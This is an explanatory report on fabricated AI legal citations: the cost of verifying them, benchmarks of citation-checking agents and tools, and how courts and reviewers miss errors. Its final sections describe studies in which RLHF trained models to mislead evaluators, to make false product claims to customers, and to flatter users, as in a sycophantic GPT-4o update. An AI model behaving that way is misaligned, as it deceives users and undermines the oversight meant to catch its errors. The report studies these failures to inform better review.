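For the last term, suppose a surviving error does the lawyer harm equal to losing five hours on average, because most go unnoticed and a few do serious harm. This figure is invented. Demir, who needed a similar number to compare AI models, knew of no empirical estimate of how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary check. At the 6.57% error rate, a draft with 30 citations has about two bad ones. If the lawyer catches 90% of them, the expected loss is about one hour, compared with nearly ten without any check.

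| How the lawyer checks 30 citations | Net value if AI saves 2.8 hours | Net value if AI saves 7.4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Full check, all of it extra work (10 minutes each) | −3.2 hours | +1.4 hours |
| Full check, mostly reading the lawyer would have done anyway (2 extra minutes each) | +0.8 hours | +5.4 hours |
| No check | −7.1 hours | −2.5 hours |

The first row comes close to Yuvaraj's paradox, because checking uses up most or all of the gain. In the second row, the lawyer keeps a useful part of it. The rows differ in whether the lawyer would have read the cases without AI. A conscientious lawyer would have read them anyway, and so should attribute only the additional work to the tool.

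*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a sharp reply to Yuvaraj on the Canadian legal website Slaw, makes this argument. It points out that lawyers have always had to verify junior colleagues' memos and expert reports, and that editing a decent draft is faster than writing one from scratch. It also objects that Yuvaraj has no timings to show that cases found by AI take longer to verify than cases found in other ways, though it offers none of its own.

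A reader who commented on the article answered that timings are unnecessary, because a lawyer can spend a long time looking for a case that does not exist. Traditional research does not create that problem. But at the error rates above, only about two citations in 30 are fabricated. If finding a good case takes ten minutes, a tool that finds 28 real and relevant ones saves 280 minutes. Even if each fake one wastes half an hour, the lawyer loses only 60 minutes. The tool therefore still saves time despite the fabricated cases, as long as the real ones are relevant.

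The commenter's other, stronger objection is that lawyers also have to worry about what AI leaves out. Opening the cited cases will not reveal a better one that the tool missed. To find it, the lawyer has to redo at least part of the original search, which cancels some of the saving that the Slaw article relies on. In the 50-state test by Afane and colleagues, Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the relevant laws, so a lawyer who needed a complete list would have had to redo most of the survey.

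The Slaw article also claims that many litigators copy citations from templates or old briefs without reading the cases. For them, a full check would be almost entirely new work, as in the first row of the table. But the tool doesn't create that work, because the rules already required them to check.

The student trial is the best direct evidence against the strongest version of the paradox. The students' recorded time already included whatever checking they did, so the table counts some checking twice when it subtracts a full check from their time savings. But a practicing lawyer who opened every source might have saved less. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites an earlier study by Schwarcz and Choi (2023) in which AI also helped law students draft faster, but still judges the failure rates of generative AI unacceptable for public defense, where a false citation can affect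 the outcome of a criminal case.

In the formula, checking time depends on the number of citations, so it need not rise in step with the time saved. A contract with no case law needs no citation checks, although the lawyer still has to review its terms. Liu and colleagues give Yuvaraj some support, since newer models put more citations into each document and choose less familiar cases. A lawyer can delete unnecessary citations, but deciding which to delete also takes time.

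A report discussed on a Lawfare podcast with the AI researcher Sayash Kapoor argues that three bottlenecks will keep AI from dramatically cutting legal costs soon: the need for human oversight, rules on who may practice law, and the tendency of opposing sides to match each other's efforts. This more modest version of the claim is easier to defend, and it allows for savings of the size found in the student trial.

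Better tools could also weaken the incentive to check. At the 1.23% error rate, the expected loss of time in the example is 1.8 hours if the lawyer skips the check and about 5.2 hours if the lawyer checks fully, including the small remaining risk. A lawyer who counted only those hours, and not the harm to the client, the opponent and the court, would skip the check, even though 31% of such drafts contain a bad citation.

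Sanctions are supposed to close this gap. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that they have, and that lawyers now check AI-generated briefs because not checking is worse for them than checking. Some penalties are severe, and Yuvaraj notes that a British judge has raised the possibility of criminal liability. But deterrence also depends on the chance of getting caught, which nobody has measured. Liu and colleagues quote a federal court in Indiana that found "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct".

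### Who pays when the filer does not check

An opponent who receives an unchecked brief does not know which citations are bad, so they have to check all of them. If the filer skips the five hours it takes to check 30 citations, the opponent and a judge's clerk may each have to spend five hours checking them. Both should be reading the main cases anyway, so not all of this work is extra. But they also have to document the errors, and the court may need to hold a hearing, as a federal court in Mississippi did in *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*. According to NYSBA, that court complained that the fictions took far longer to respond to than to create.

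Fee awards show what some of this work costs. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, the amount the lawyers had to pay included $95,000 for the other side's legal fees in responding to the briefs with fake citations. In *Cassata v. Michael Macrina Architect*, a New York case, the law firm had to pay $8,000. These sums cover more than looking up citations, and opponents get them only if they find the errors and a judge orders payment. The public pays for the time of judges and clerks. Clients can also face delays, as Farris did when he had to wait for new briefs.

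The total burden of checking could grow even if tools become more accurate. Liu and colleagues cite Cheng-chi Chang's argument that cheaper drafting will lead people to file more documents. If filings doubled while the error rate per filing fell by a third, courts would receive a third more errors (2 × 2/3 ≈ 1.33) and twice as many documents to check.

People without lawyers are the least able to verify citations, yet they have much the same duty to do so. Rule 11 applies to them, and the Texas rule would too. In *Matter of Julien v. Arthur* (2026), a New York appeals court held that filing an unverified AI-written brief containing false information is frivolous conduct even when the party has no lawyer.

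Liu and colleagues report that commercial databases routinely bill up to $100 per query. At that price, looking up 30 citations would cost $3,000, the same as the median sum courts have ordered lawyers to pay. CourtListener is free but incomplete. In tests with real briefs written before ChatGPT, it returned no result for 132 genuine citations, so a failed search there does not prove that a case is fake. Even when CourtListener has the case, missing page numbers and the lack of a citator can prevent a full check.

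Many people who use AI for legal problems may not check its advice. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) analyzed 153 first-hand accounts of such use posted on Reddit, along with 5,341 reactions from other users. A minority described verifying the advice, for instance by asking several AI models or posting it for others to judge, but neither method replaces reading the case. Some of the others may have checked without mentioning it.

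The first step, checking that a case exists, is much easier in Canada than in the United States, where it can require a paid subscription. CanLII, a nonprofit maintained by Canada's law societies, gives everyone free access to judgments from all Canadian courts, with generally complete coverage since 2001. Liu and colleagues quote an Ontario human rights tribunal that said checking whether AI-cited cases exist takes only "a simple search on CanLII". Someone without legal training would still have to read and understand the judgment.

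## Can software check the citations instead?

Software with a good database catches nearly every citation to a case that doesn't exist, and most of those that attach one case's name to another's number. It is much less reliable at judging whether a real case supports the lawyer's claim, and it wrongly flags many sound citations. Several companies sell citation checkers to lawyers, but there appears to be no published independent test of them.

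### Looking up a case and judging what it supports

Software can check whether a case exists and has the right name just by looking up the citation in a database, without a language model. To judge whether the case supports the claim, it also has to read the opinion and compare it with what the lawyer wrote.

Language models seem to be better at checking citations than at producing them. The best score for naming authorities in *LegalCiteBench* was 6.8 out of 100. In the same benchmark, the best scores were 75.6 for spotting citation errors and 96.1 for verifying and correcting a case, according to Phala, a technology company.

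### An agent that searches case law

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark, LePhantomCite, to test both tasks. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeals briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 statements of holdings that language models had written for Dahl and colleagues' study, and checked each one in Westlaw. The 1,300 excerpts contain 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 have an error.

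Liu and colleagues' checker is an agent, a language model that chooses one action at a time. It can look up a citation in CourtListener, open an opinion, search its text or search the web. After each action it updates a written list of the citations, quotations and holdings in the excerpt, marking each as correct, hallucinated or pending. It must finish within 30 steps. They ran five models this way and also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the Claude Opus 4.8 model with access to CourtListener and the web.

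Recall is the share of errors that a checker finds, and precision is the share of its flags that point to real errors. On the 390 test excerpts, GPT-5 had the highest recall, at 84.4%, but its precision was only 40.8%, so about six in ten of its flags were false alarms. Claude Code had lower recall, at 62.8%, but higher precision, at 76.1%. GPT-5 found 58.2% of the errors without the search tools.

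| Planted error | Share found by GPT-5 agent | Share found by Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name and citation do not match | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misstated holding | 83.2% | 66.4% |

Some of these scores probably overstate how well the checkers work. The planted nonexistent cases came from invented series of law reports, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th", so a model could spot them without a search, but chatbots can also invent cases in real series. Most of the misstated holdings, apparently about 258 of 416, came from the model-written statements. Since 86% of those statements were wrong, a checker that flagged all of them would have had perfect recall and 86% precision on that part of the test.

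GPT-5 also flagged more than ten real mistakes in the original briefs that lawyers would want to catch before filing. One citation gave the volume number as 216 instead of 276, and one quotation had "jurisdiction over all" where the source has "jurisdiction of all".

Many of GPT-5's misses had little to do with law. Liu and colleagues attribute 36.7% of them to the agent running out of steps and 30.6% to unreliable behavior, such as stopping before it had checked everything. The agent often repeated a search that had just failed. Allowing more steps would probably help, but checking a real brief also takes more steps. The median excerpt had two citations and GPT-5 averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt, so a brief with 30 citations might take about 230.

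### Missing cases and missing page numbers

A checker can only confirm cases that are in its database. CourtListener could not find 2,854 (about 10%) of the 27,949 distinct citations in the briefs that Liu and colleagues collected. Most of these used Westlaw's or Lexis's own numbering. Since the briefs predate ChatGPT, nearly all of the missing cases must be real. A program that treated every failed lookup as a fake would therefore raise about five false alarms in a typical brief with 50 citations.

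Better models are less likely to treat a missing case as fake. Of the genuine citations in the test set that CourtListener lacked, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9%, GPT-5 25.0% and Claude Code 10.9%. In one excerpt, GPT-5 could not find *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442. It searched the web, found a Pennsylvania federal court document that cited the case by the same number, and correctly accepted the citation.

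That method was safe for a brief written before 2022. It is riskier now that so many court filings contain fabricated citations, because a web search for an invented case may turn up another document that cites it.

Page numbers are a bigger gap. Of the opinions the agents retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers, and no checker can confirm that a passage is on page 767 if the text has no page breaks. But missing data can't explain all the missed wrong pages, because GPT-5 found more than half of them and Claude Code almost none, although both could use CourtListener and the web. GPT-5 spent more than a third of its actions searching inside opinions it had already opened.

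A company can pay to fill some of these gaps. Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026) describes a citation checker from the legal technology company Filevine. The checker uses CourtListener's opinions and adds licensed reporter citations and page numbers where they are missing.

### When the checker has the page in front of it

In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) avoided the data problem by giving the models the text of the cited page. Verma used about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from legal briefs, limited to those that directly support a legal claim. Verma left some unchanged and altered others in one of three ways, then asked 14 configurations of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models whether each was "on point".

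| Change to the citation | Share caught in court opinions | Share caught in briefs |
|---|---|---|
| A case from an unrelated document | 95–100% | 93–100% |
| Another case cited in the same document | 74–93% | Not tested |
| The same case, wrong page | 37–61% | 52–83% |

The models also flagged between 4% and 44% of the sound citations in court opinions, which is their false positive rate.

In one example, a court quoted a securities case for the point that "statements must be analyzed in context". The quotation is on page 364, but Verma changed the number to 371, a page that describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation anyway, wrote that the page explicitly made the point about context, and gave a quotation that isn't on that page.

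For about two thirds of the wrong pages that GPT-5 accepted, its explanation said the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that it does not. Among GPT-5's misses where the lawyer or judge had used a quotation, the quoted words were missing from the page 92% of the time. An ordinary text search that allowed for brackets and omitted words would have caught many of those. A good checker should therefore use a language model only for what simpler software can't do.

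To validate the test, three legal analysts with litigation experience labeled 23 citations from each collection without seeing the intended labels. They matched those labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs, so some of the "wrong" pages may support the claim, and a model that accepted them would have been right. The sample is small, but correcting for this is unlikely to change the overall conclusion. If 12% of the "wrong" pages in opinions did support the claim, and the models had accepted all of them, the best recall would rise from 61% to 69%.

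Citing the wrong page of the right case is often a nuisance rather than a false statement of law, because the support may be a few pages away. The result matters mainly because the models accepted wrong pages for dealing with the same dispute or doctrine, and a misstated holding would pass the same test.

Verma also tried stricter instructions, which told the models to look for quoted words and check the specific claim. This led the models to flag more sound citations as well as more bad ones. GPT-5 caught 68.8% of wrong pages in court opinions, up from 55.5%, but the share of sound citations it wrongly flagged rose from 11.6% to 16.9%. The newest models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are now several releases old. Current models may do better, but newer models in the study weren't always better, since GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning caught fewer wrong pages than GPT-5.

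Models score much higher when they can read the whole opinion and the errors are more blatant. *When Citations Mislead* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested seven models on 3,396 short descriptions of decisions by New York's highest court. The court's opinions supported some descriptions, contradicted others and did not address the rest. Six of the models were right at least 90% of the time, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 97%. That model apparently also wrote the descriptions, which may have given it an advantage.

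Together, the seven models marked 4.3% of the contradicted claims as supported, compared with 15.4% of the claims that the opinion never addressed. They caught 86% of the descriptions that attributed the majority's ruling to the dissent or vice versa, but 96% of those that reversed the outcome.

Some of the mistakes are debatable. One opinion upheld a conviction under a numbered section of New York's traffic law, and the description identified the crime as leaving the scene of a personal injury accident. The section does cover that crime, but the opinion doesn't say so, so Demir and Canbaz count the answer "supported" as wrong, though a lawyer might well disagree. More broadly, Demir and Canbaz worry that a model may approve a claim because it is generally true, even though the cited case doesn't establish it.

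### One wrong page among fifty citations

A checker's usefulness also depends on how rare errors are. In LePhantomCite, about one citation in four had an error. In most briefs the error rate should be much lower, so a larger share of the checker's flags will be false alarms.

Suppose a brief has 50 citations, one of which gives the wrong page. Suppose also that the software checking them catches 60% of incorrect citations and mistakenly flags 13% of correct ones, about what GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning achieved on court opinions.

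expected false alarms: 49 × 0.13 ≈ 6.4

chance that it flags the wrong page: 0.6

share of flags that are right: 0.6 / (0.6 + 6.4) ≈ 9%

The lawyer gets about seven flags, nearly all of them false alarms, and two times in five the real error isn't flagged. Other models in Verma's study balance false alarms and missed errors differently, but none avoids the problem.

| Checker | Recall on wrong pages | False positive rate | False alarms in this brief | Chance of missing the error |
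|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 2 | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 6 | 40% |
| GPT-4.1, stricter instructions | 66.2% | 22.7% | 11 | 34% |
| GPT-4o-mini, stricter instructions | 82.6% | 64.2% | 31 | 17% |

The missed error is a more serious problem than the six false alarms, which a lawyer can tolerate. Checking the false alarms at ten minutes each takes about an hour, while checking all 50 citations would take more than eight.

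For a court, the false alarms matter more. Liu and colleagues suggest courts could screen filings automatically when they arrive, or before. At a false positive rate of 13%, a brief with 50 sound citations would almost certainly get at least one flag (1 − 0.87^50 ≈ 99.9%). A clerk could use the flags to decide where to look first, but a judge could not treat a flag as evidence that the filer was careless. Screening only for nonexistent cases would be more practical if the court had a complete database.

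### Asking a second model

One way to catch more errors is to compare two models' answers and send disagreements to a person. Demir tried this in his multiple-choice experiment on missing holdings, accepting Gemini 3.8 Flash's answer only if the much cheaper decision model pplx-decider chose the same option. The results below come from 3,720 questions.

| | Correct answers | Wrong citations | Unnecessary reviews |
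|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash alone | 78.5% | 18.4% | 3.0% |
| Accepted only if both models agree | 78.0% | 9.4% | 12.7% |

The rule cut wrong citations by about half and added about 1% to the cost of running the software. It also quadrupled unnecessary reviews, in which a person has to look at a question even though the right holding was among the options.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than a wasted review. If it is *k* times as bad, the two approaches cost:

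Gemini alone: 18.4*k* + 3.0

both models: 9.4*k* + 12.7

They are equal when *k* is about 1.1, so the rule is worth using if a wrong citation is even slightly worse than an unneeded check. A wrong citation in a court filing is surely much worse. When Demir set *k* at 10, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of the questions to a person, and wrong citations fell to about 2% or less.

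The rule has a limit because different models make some of the same mistakes. In about half of the cases where Gemini chose a wrong holding, pplx-decider chose the same wrong holding. Both may choose a wrong holding if it resembles the right one.

Demir and Canbaz are more hopeful about combining models, because the seven they tested were all wrong on only 8 of 3,396 claims. But at least four were wrong on 158 claims, or 4.7%, so a majority vote would have done worse than the best model alone, which was wrong on about 3%. Accepting only unanimous answers would let very few errors through, but a person would have to check roughly a fifth of the claims or more, since the weakest model was wrong on 19%.

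### What the companies have shown

Black's *ABA Journal* column *Fighting Hallucinations* lists seven citation checkers. LawDroid's CiteCheck AI looks up citations in public databases such as CourtListener. CiteSentinel, which starts at $19.99 per document, also confirms only that cases are valid. BriefCatch's RealityCheck and Clearbrief's Cite Check Report, which work inside Microsoft Word, also try to judge whether the source supports the text. Black advises lawyers to ask about accuracy but gives no accuracy figures for any of the seven tools.

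The companies' own evidence comes mostly from briefs already known to be faulty. BriefCatch advertises that its RealityCheck tool catches wrong pincites and misstated holdings, among other errors. Above the Law's *New Tool Catches AI Hallucinations in Legal Briefs* (2026) reports that the company ran the tool on the brief in *Fletcher v. Experian*, for which the Fifth Circuit had sanctioned a lawyer. According to CFOtech Australia, BriefCatch says the tool found seven errors that the court had not mentioned. The result is promising, but one brief can't establish how often the tool misses errors or flags sound citations.

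Filevine has done a larger test, which it shared with Legal Tech Monitor but has not published. The company took 68 federal cases in which judges had identified suspected AI errors in lawyers' filings, and ran the briefs through its checker with general web search blocked. Of 2,073 citations, the software verified 61.8% and flagged 38.2% for review. It marked 8.4% as severe, meaning the brief misdescribed the holding or the citation led to the wrong case or to no case.

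According to Filevine, the checker caught the same defects the courts had flagged. It also found that one brief had cited *Watson v. State of California* as imposing a duty to summon medical care, even though the opinion describes the statute as granting broad immunity and Watson lost.

The average brief in this test had about 30 citations, of which the software flagged 12, so a lawyer would still have had to review more than a third of the citations in these bad briefs. Some flags meant only that the software could not obtain the source. The test apparently included no briefs known to be sound, so it gives no false positive rate, and the reported results don't include recall.

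LawNext's *Clearbrief Launches Cite Check Report* (2025) explains that Clearbrief avoids generative AI, so its checker cannot invent anything. The software scores how closely each cited source matches the writer's text in meaning, and a low score is a warning. This avoids the false explanations that Verma found. But a misstated holding can closely match an argument that the court described and rejected, so a high score may reflect a shared topic rather than support.

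The closest independent comparison covers academic references. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five checkers on documents with hallucinated references. They found the checkers useful for early warnings but limited by database gaps, mistakes in extracting references and inconsistent results.

Lawyers already rely on software called citators for one part of the check, whether a case is still good law, but these tools are less dependable than many people assume. Legal Tech Monitor describes a 2018 study by law librarian Paul Hellyer of 357 pairs of cases. In each pair, at least one of three citators had reported that the later case treated the earlier one negatively. All three agreed on only 53 pairs. Hellyer judged that Shepard's had missed or mislabeled the treatment in 33% of the pairs and KeyCite in 38%. These rates apply only to pairs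 that at least one citator had flagged, not to every case a lawyer looks up.

Language models are not an easy replacement for human checking. *CaseFacts* (2026) tested them on 6,294 legal claims, some of which relied on overruled decisions. Unrestricted web search made the models less accurate because it brought in precedents from unreliable sources.

### Would lawyers read less?

A checker could lead lawyers to open fewer of the cases they cite, and there is at least one example of false reassurance. In *Coomer v. Lindell*, lawyers for the chief executive of MyPillow filed a brief with about 30 defective citations. *What went wrong* (2025), by Clearbrief, which sells a rival product, quotes correspondence in which one of the lawyers wrote that a Westlaw analysis of the brief "didn't flag us for any obviously bad case law". The lawyer described the Westlaw feature as mainly suggesting stronger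 cases, so the lack of flags was weak evidence that the citations were right.

The effect of a checker depends on what the lawyer would have read without it. In the earlier example of a brief with 50 citations and one wrong page, suppose the lawyer recognizes the error 90% of the time after opening the source.

| What the lawyer opens | Sources opened | Chance of catching the error |
|---|---|---|
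| Everything, without a checker | 50 | 90% |
| A random half, without a checker | 25 | 45% |
| Only what the checker flags | about 7 | 54% |
| The flagged citations and half of the rest | about 28 | 72% |

Because the checker's recall is 60%, a lawyer who opens only the flagged citations will catch more errors than before only if they used to check less than 60% of citations. A lawyer who used to check half will catch slightly more with far less work, but one who used to check everything will catch far fewer. Relying on the checker is much more reasonable for nonexistent cases, where its recall is close to 100%, but a lawyer who checks only for those will miss real cases that are misdescribed.

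Nobody appears to have measured how lawyers' reading changes when they get such a tool. Verma did not compare the models with human review or observe lawyers using them. In the experiments on other users, people corrected fewer machine errors when doing so took extra work, which is reason for concern. A false statement that the page "expressly states" the lawyer's point would make opening the page seem even less necessary.

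Courts still expect lawyers to read what they cite, and the companies don't say otherwise. Filevine's chief executive, Ryan Anderson, told Legal Tech Monitor that "a human still has to take a look". His product displays each claim next to what the software found in the opinion. The lawyer can check the claim faster if the software quotes the court, with enough surrounding text to tell a ruling from an argument. A model's paraphrase is not enough for this check, because it is also AI output and could be wrong.

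## What does the legal record show about supervising AI through human review?

Lawyers and judges have approved many false statements they could have caught by opening the cited source. AI developers also depend on human approval, since they train models partly on people's ratings of answers. If raters check as little as these lawyers did, training could favor convincing answers over correct ones. Some experiments suggest this can happen, but the best-known one has serious flaws, and nobody has traced a legal research tool's error to this effect. The court cases are also better evidence of how much effort people put into checking than of what they are able to judge.

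### How ratings shape a model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, then adjust the original model so that its answers earn higher predicted scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates the effect with an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. A large Llama model without this training names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida and John McCain. A model trained with RLHF and similar methods gives only the name.

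Developers want correct answers, but a reward model can only predict what raters approve. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how raters' mistakes pass into a model's behavior. In their idealized version of RLHF, training changes the probability of each answer as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β is the strength of the training. In the most common type of reward model, the difference between two answers' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the first to the second. When β is 1, training therefore multiplies each answer's probability by its odds of beating a correct answer, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

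Suppose, using made-up figures, that raters check whether a cited case exists but don't read it. They reject a fabricated case 95% of the time. But 60% of the time they prefer an answer that misdescribes a real case to a correct answer, because the misdescribed case seems to support the user more directly.

| Answer | Share before training | Odds of beating a correct answer | Share after training |
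|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 1 | 45% |
| Misdescribes a real case | 40% | 60/40 = 1.5 | 54% |
| Cites an invented case | 10% | 5/95 ≈ 0.05 | 0.5% |

Invented cases nearly disappear, but correct answers also become rarer, so anyone counting only invented cases would see progress. If the raters read the opinions and preferred the correct answer to the one that misdescribes a case nine times in ten, the same training would make 91% of the answers correct.

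Shapira and colleagues tested a related bias towards answers that agree with a user's mistake. They had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many factual questions, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When they picked the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger sets, agreement with the mistake became more common on those questions and less common on the others. Bad ratings can therefore make a model worse, but on most of these questions the correcting answers scored higher.

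The evidence that legal tools share this bias is mixed. Sycophancy contributed to few of the hallucinations in the 2024 audit. But LLRX describes tests by Anna Guo in which most AI tools reinforced false premises in leading questions.

### Can training make wrong answers more convincing?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test with human reviewers. People judged a model's answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which version had written each one. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a story of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had the story and three minutes to judge the answer. In the other task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and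 could write and run their own tests.

Accuracy barely changed after training, but evaluators approved more answers. The table shows how often they approved answers to questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
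| Story questions, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the models were trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the stories in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540). Both versions of the story model invented evidence, but people found the trained model's inventions more convincing. In one case, the trained model made up a quotation full of statistics about academic publishing, and an evaluator agreed with the answer because of the "statement and statistics".

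This is an early result from small models, and it has not held up well. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short during training that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained. The reward model was not given the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check whether the answer was right.

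Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used general chatbot ratings, this time with a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but removed the text again, the model learned little, though its accuracy didn't fall. They did not repeat the human evaluations, the other story experiment or the programming experiment, where the code had also cut off about a third of the prompts.

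Wen's team defended the design in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. The team wrote that many companies train on shortened texts, and that it had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long article. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentioned this.

The criticism seriously weakens the experiment as evidence about RLHF in general. But a reward model that is not given the story is much like a rater who approves a legal answer without opening the case. That similarity also makes the corrected run encouraging, since the model became much more accurate when both it and the reward model were given the source. However, people did not judge the model's remaining wrong answers, so the run doesn't show whether those answers became more convincing, which can happen even as a model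 becomes more accurate.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied an AI shopping assistant whose customers could see prices but not product features. It compared small Llama models before and after RLHF aimed at immediate customer satisfaction. When Llama-3-8b had no information about the feature a customer wanted, it claimed the product had it in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% afterwards. When its information showed that the feature was missing or unsuitable, the rate of false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The model's internal estimates of what was true changed much less than its claims did.

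A legal tool that finds no authority and cites a case anyway makes a similar mistake. But unlike the customers, who had to rely on the assistant, a lawyer can look the case up. A sensible developer also wouldn't rate legal answers only by the user's immediate satisfaction.

A milder version of the problem appeared in a widely used product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably contributed. Some of the company's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the trial users, who liked it, and released the update.

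### Did the lawyers fail to look, or fail to see?

Researchers call supervision weak when supervisors cannot, or in practice do not, reliably tell good output from bad. Law is a useful place to study weak supervision because conditions there are unusually favorable for catching errors. The authority behind a claim is usually a document that anyone with the right database can read. The person who approves a filing signs it and can lose money or a license over a false citation, and the other side has a reason to look for errors. A paid rater usually has no opponent and no license at stake. If lawyers approve false legal claims, that suggests, but does not prove, that raters will too.

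That conclusion depends on why the lawyers failed. Steven Howe, Rudy Renfer and Richard Rollo all filed quotations that did not appear in the cited cases. Each could have discovered this with a text search, which requires no legal skill, so their cases are evidence about how much effort the lawyers put into checking.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats mistakes caused by limited time, attention or care as a problem that developers can reduce but never eliminate. It treats people's inability to evaluate very difficult work as fundamental, because more care would not solve it. Many researchers worry most about this second problem, since future models may produce work that no human can assess. Invented cases are at the opposite extreme, because a person can easily check whether a case exists.

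Misstated holdings take more skill to catch because a reader has to understand the opinion, and even the trained graders in the 2024 audit sometimes disagreed. Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* said that misleading summaries were harder to detect than obvious citation errors. But a competent lawyer with an hour to spare can usually work out what a court decided, so even with these errors, reviewers more often lack time than ability.

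The evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues were also short of time. They had three minutes, but a story of 5,000 tokens has roughly 3,750 words and takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. People with no time limit supplied the correct answers, so the task was within human ability.

Developers can also get better checking from raters than courts get from lawyers. They can pay raters to spend an hour on one answer, have several people rate it independently, and mix in answers with known errors to see who finds them. They don't need raters to catch invented cases, because software can look up each citation and lower the reward if it finds nothing. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of predicted approval, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often. A simple lookup can't establish what a case held, so rewarding accurate descriptions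 of holdings still requires a person or model to read the opinion properly.

It is unknown whether any of this happens with legal tools. The vendors do not publish how they or their suppliers trained the models, who rated the legal answers or whether the raters opened the sources. Many of the known errors have other plausible explanations, such as a failed search, a losing argument mistaken for a ruling, or tests that reward guessing. LLRX notes that RLHF often makes models overconfident, but it attributes this to benchmarks that favor definite answers, which is the same incentive to guess. The court cases make careless ratings more plausible, but they are not evidence that such ratings caused the errors.

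### What does each reviewer add?

A false citation in a brief may pass five people before it affects a decision.

| Reviewer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Knows which passages came from AI | Wants to finish the draft |
| Supervisor | Has experience and often signs the filing | May assume that the author checked |
| Opponent | Gains from exposing an error | May lack time, money or a lawyer |
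| Clerk | Reads both sides without a stake in either | Has many other filings to read |
| Judge | Can demand the sources and punish the filer | May adopt one side's text |

Five reviewers sound like plenty. If each caught half of all errors and their misses were independent, only about 3% of errors would get past all of them (0.5^5). But some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose half are invented cases, which each reviewer catches 90% of the time, and half are misstated holdings, which each catches 10% of the time. Each reviewer still catches half of the errors overall, but far more survive:

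0.5 × 0.1^5 + 0.5 × 0.9^5 ≈ 30%

Nearly all the remaining errors are misstated holdings. The fifth reviewer adds very little, since 33% of the errors would remain after four. If the fifth reviewer instead read every cited opinion and caught 90% of both kinds of error, about 3% would remain. Adding one reviewer who works differently from the others therefore helps more than adding several who read the same way.

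Reviewers also miss the same errors because they trust one another. *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) describes a dispute between ex-partners over a dog. One lawyer cited a nonexistent decision, *Marriage of Twigg*, which her client had found in a Reddit article by a pet blogger. The opposing lawyer didn't object, and then included *Twigg* in the order she drafted for the court. The court commissioner approved the order.

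The ex-partner's lawyer pointed out the fake case only after he had appealed and the other lawyer had cited it again. The lawyer who had introduced *Twigg* initially insisted it was real and supplied further false details, possibly from an AI tool. She later said she had assumed the citations in the court's record "had already been vetted". The appeals court fined her $5,000 but let the order stand, because the ex-partner's own lawyer had drafted it.

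Mixon's *Citation Laundering* (2026) uses the case to show how a fake citation gains legitimacy as it passes through real legal documents. Each approval made the next person less likely to check it. The origin of *Twigg* is unclear, and a human may have invented it, but an AI fabrication could spread the same way.

Of the five, the opponent is the most likely to read differently, because only the opponent benefits from an error. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes an October 2025 ruling that awarded a plaintiff's lawyer fees for dealing with false citations in the defendant's motion. The court let the defendant refile the motion without those citations but not replace them with new authority, so the plaintiff's lawyer had a weaker motion to answer.

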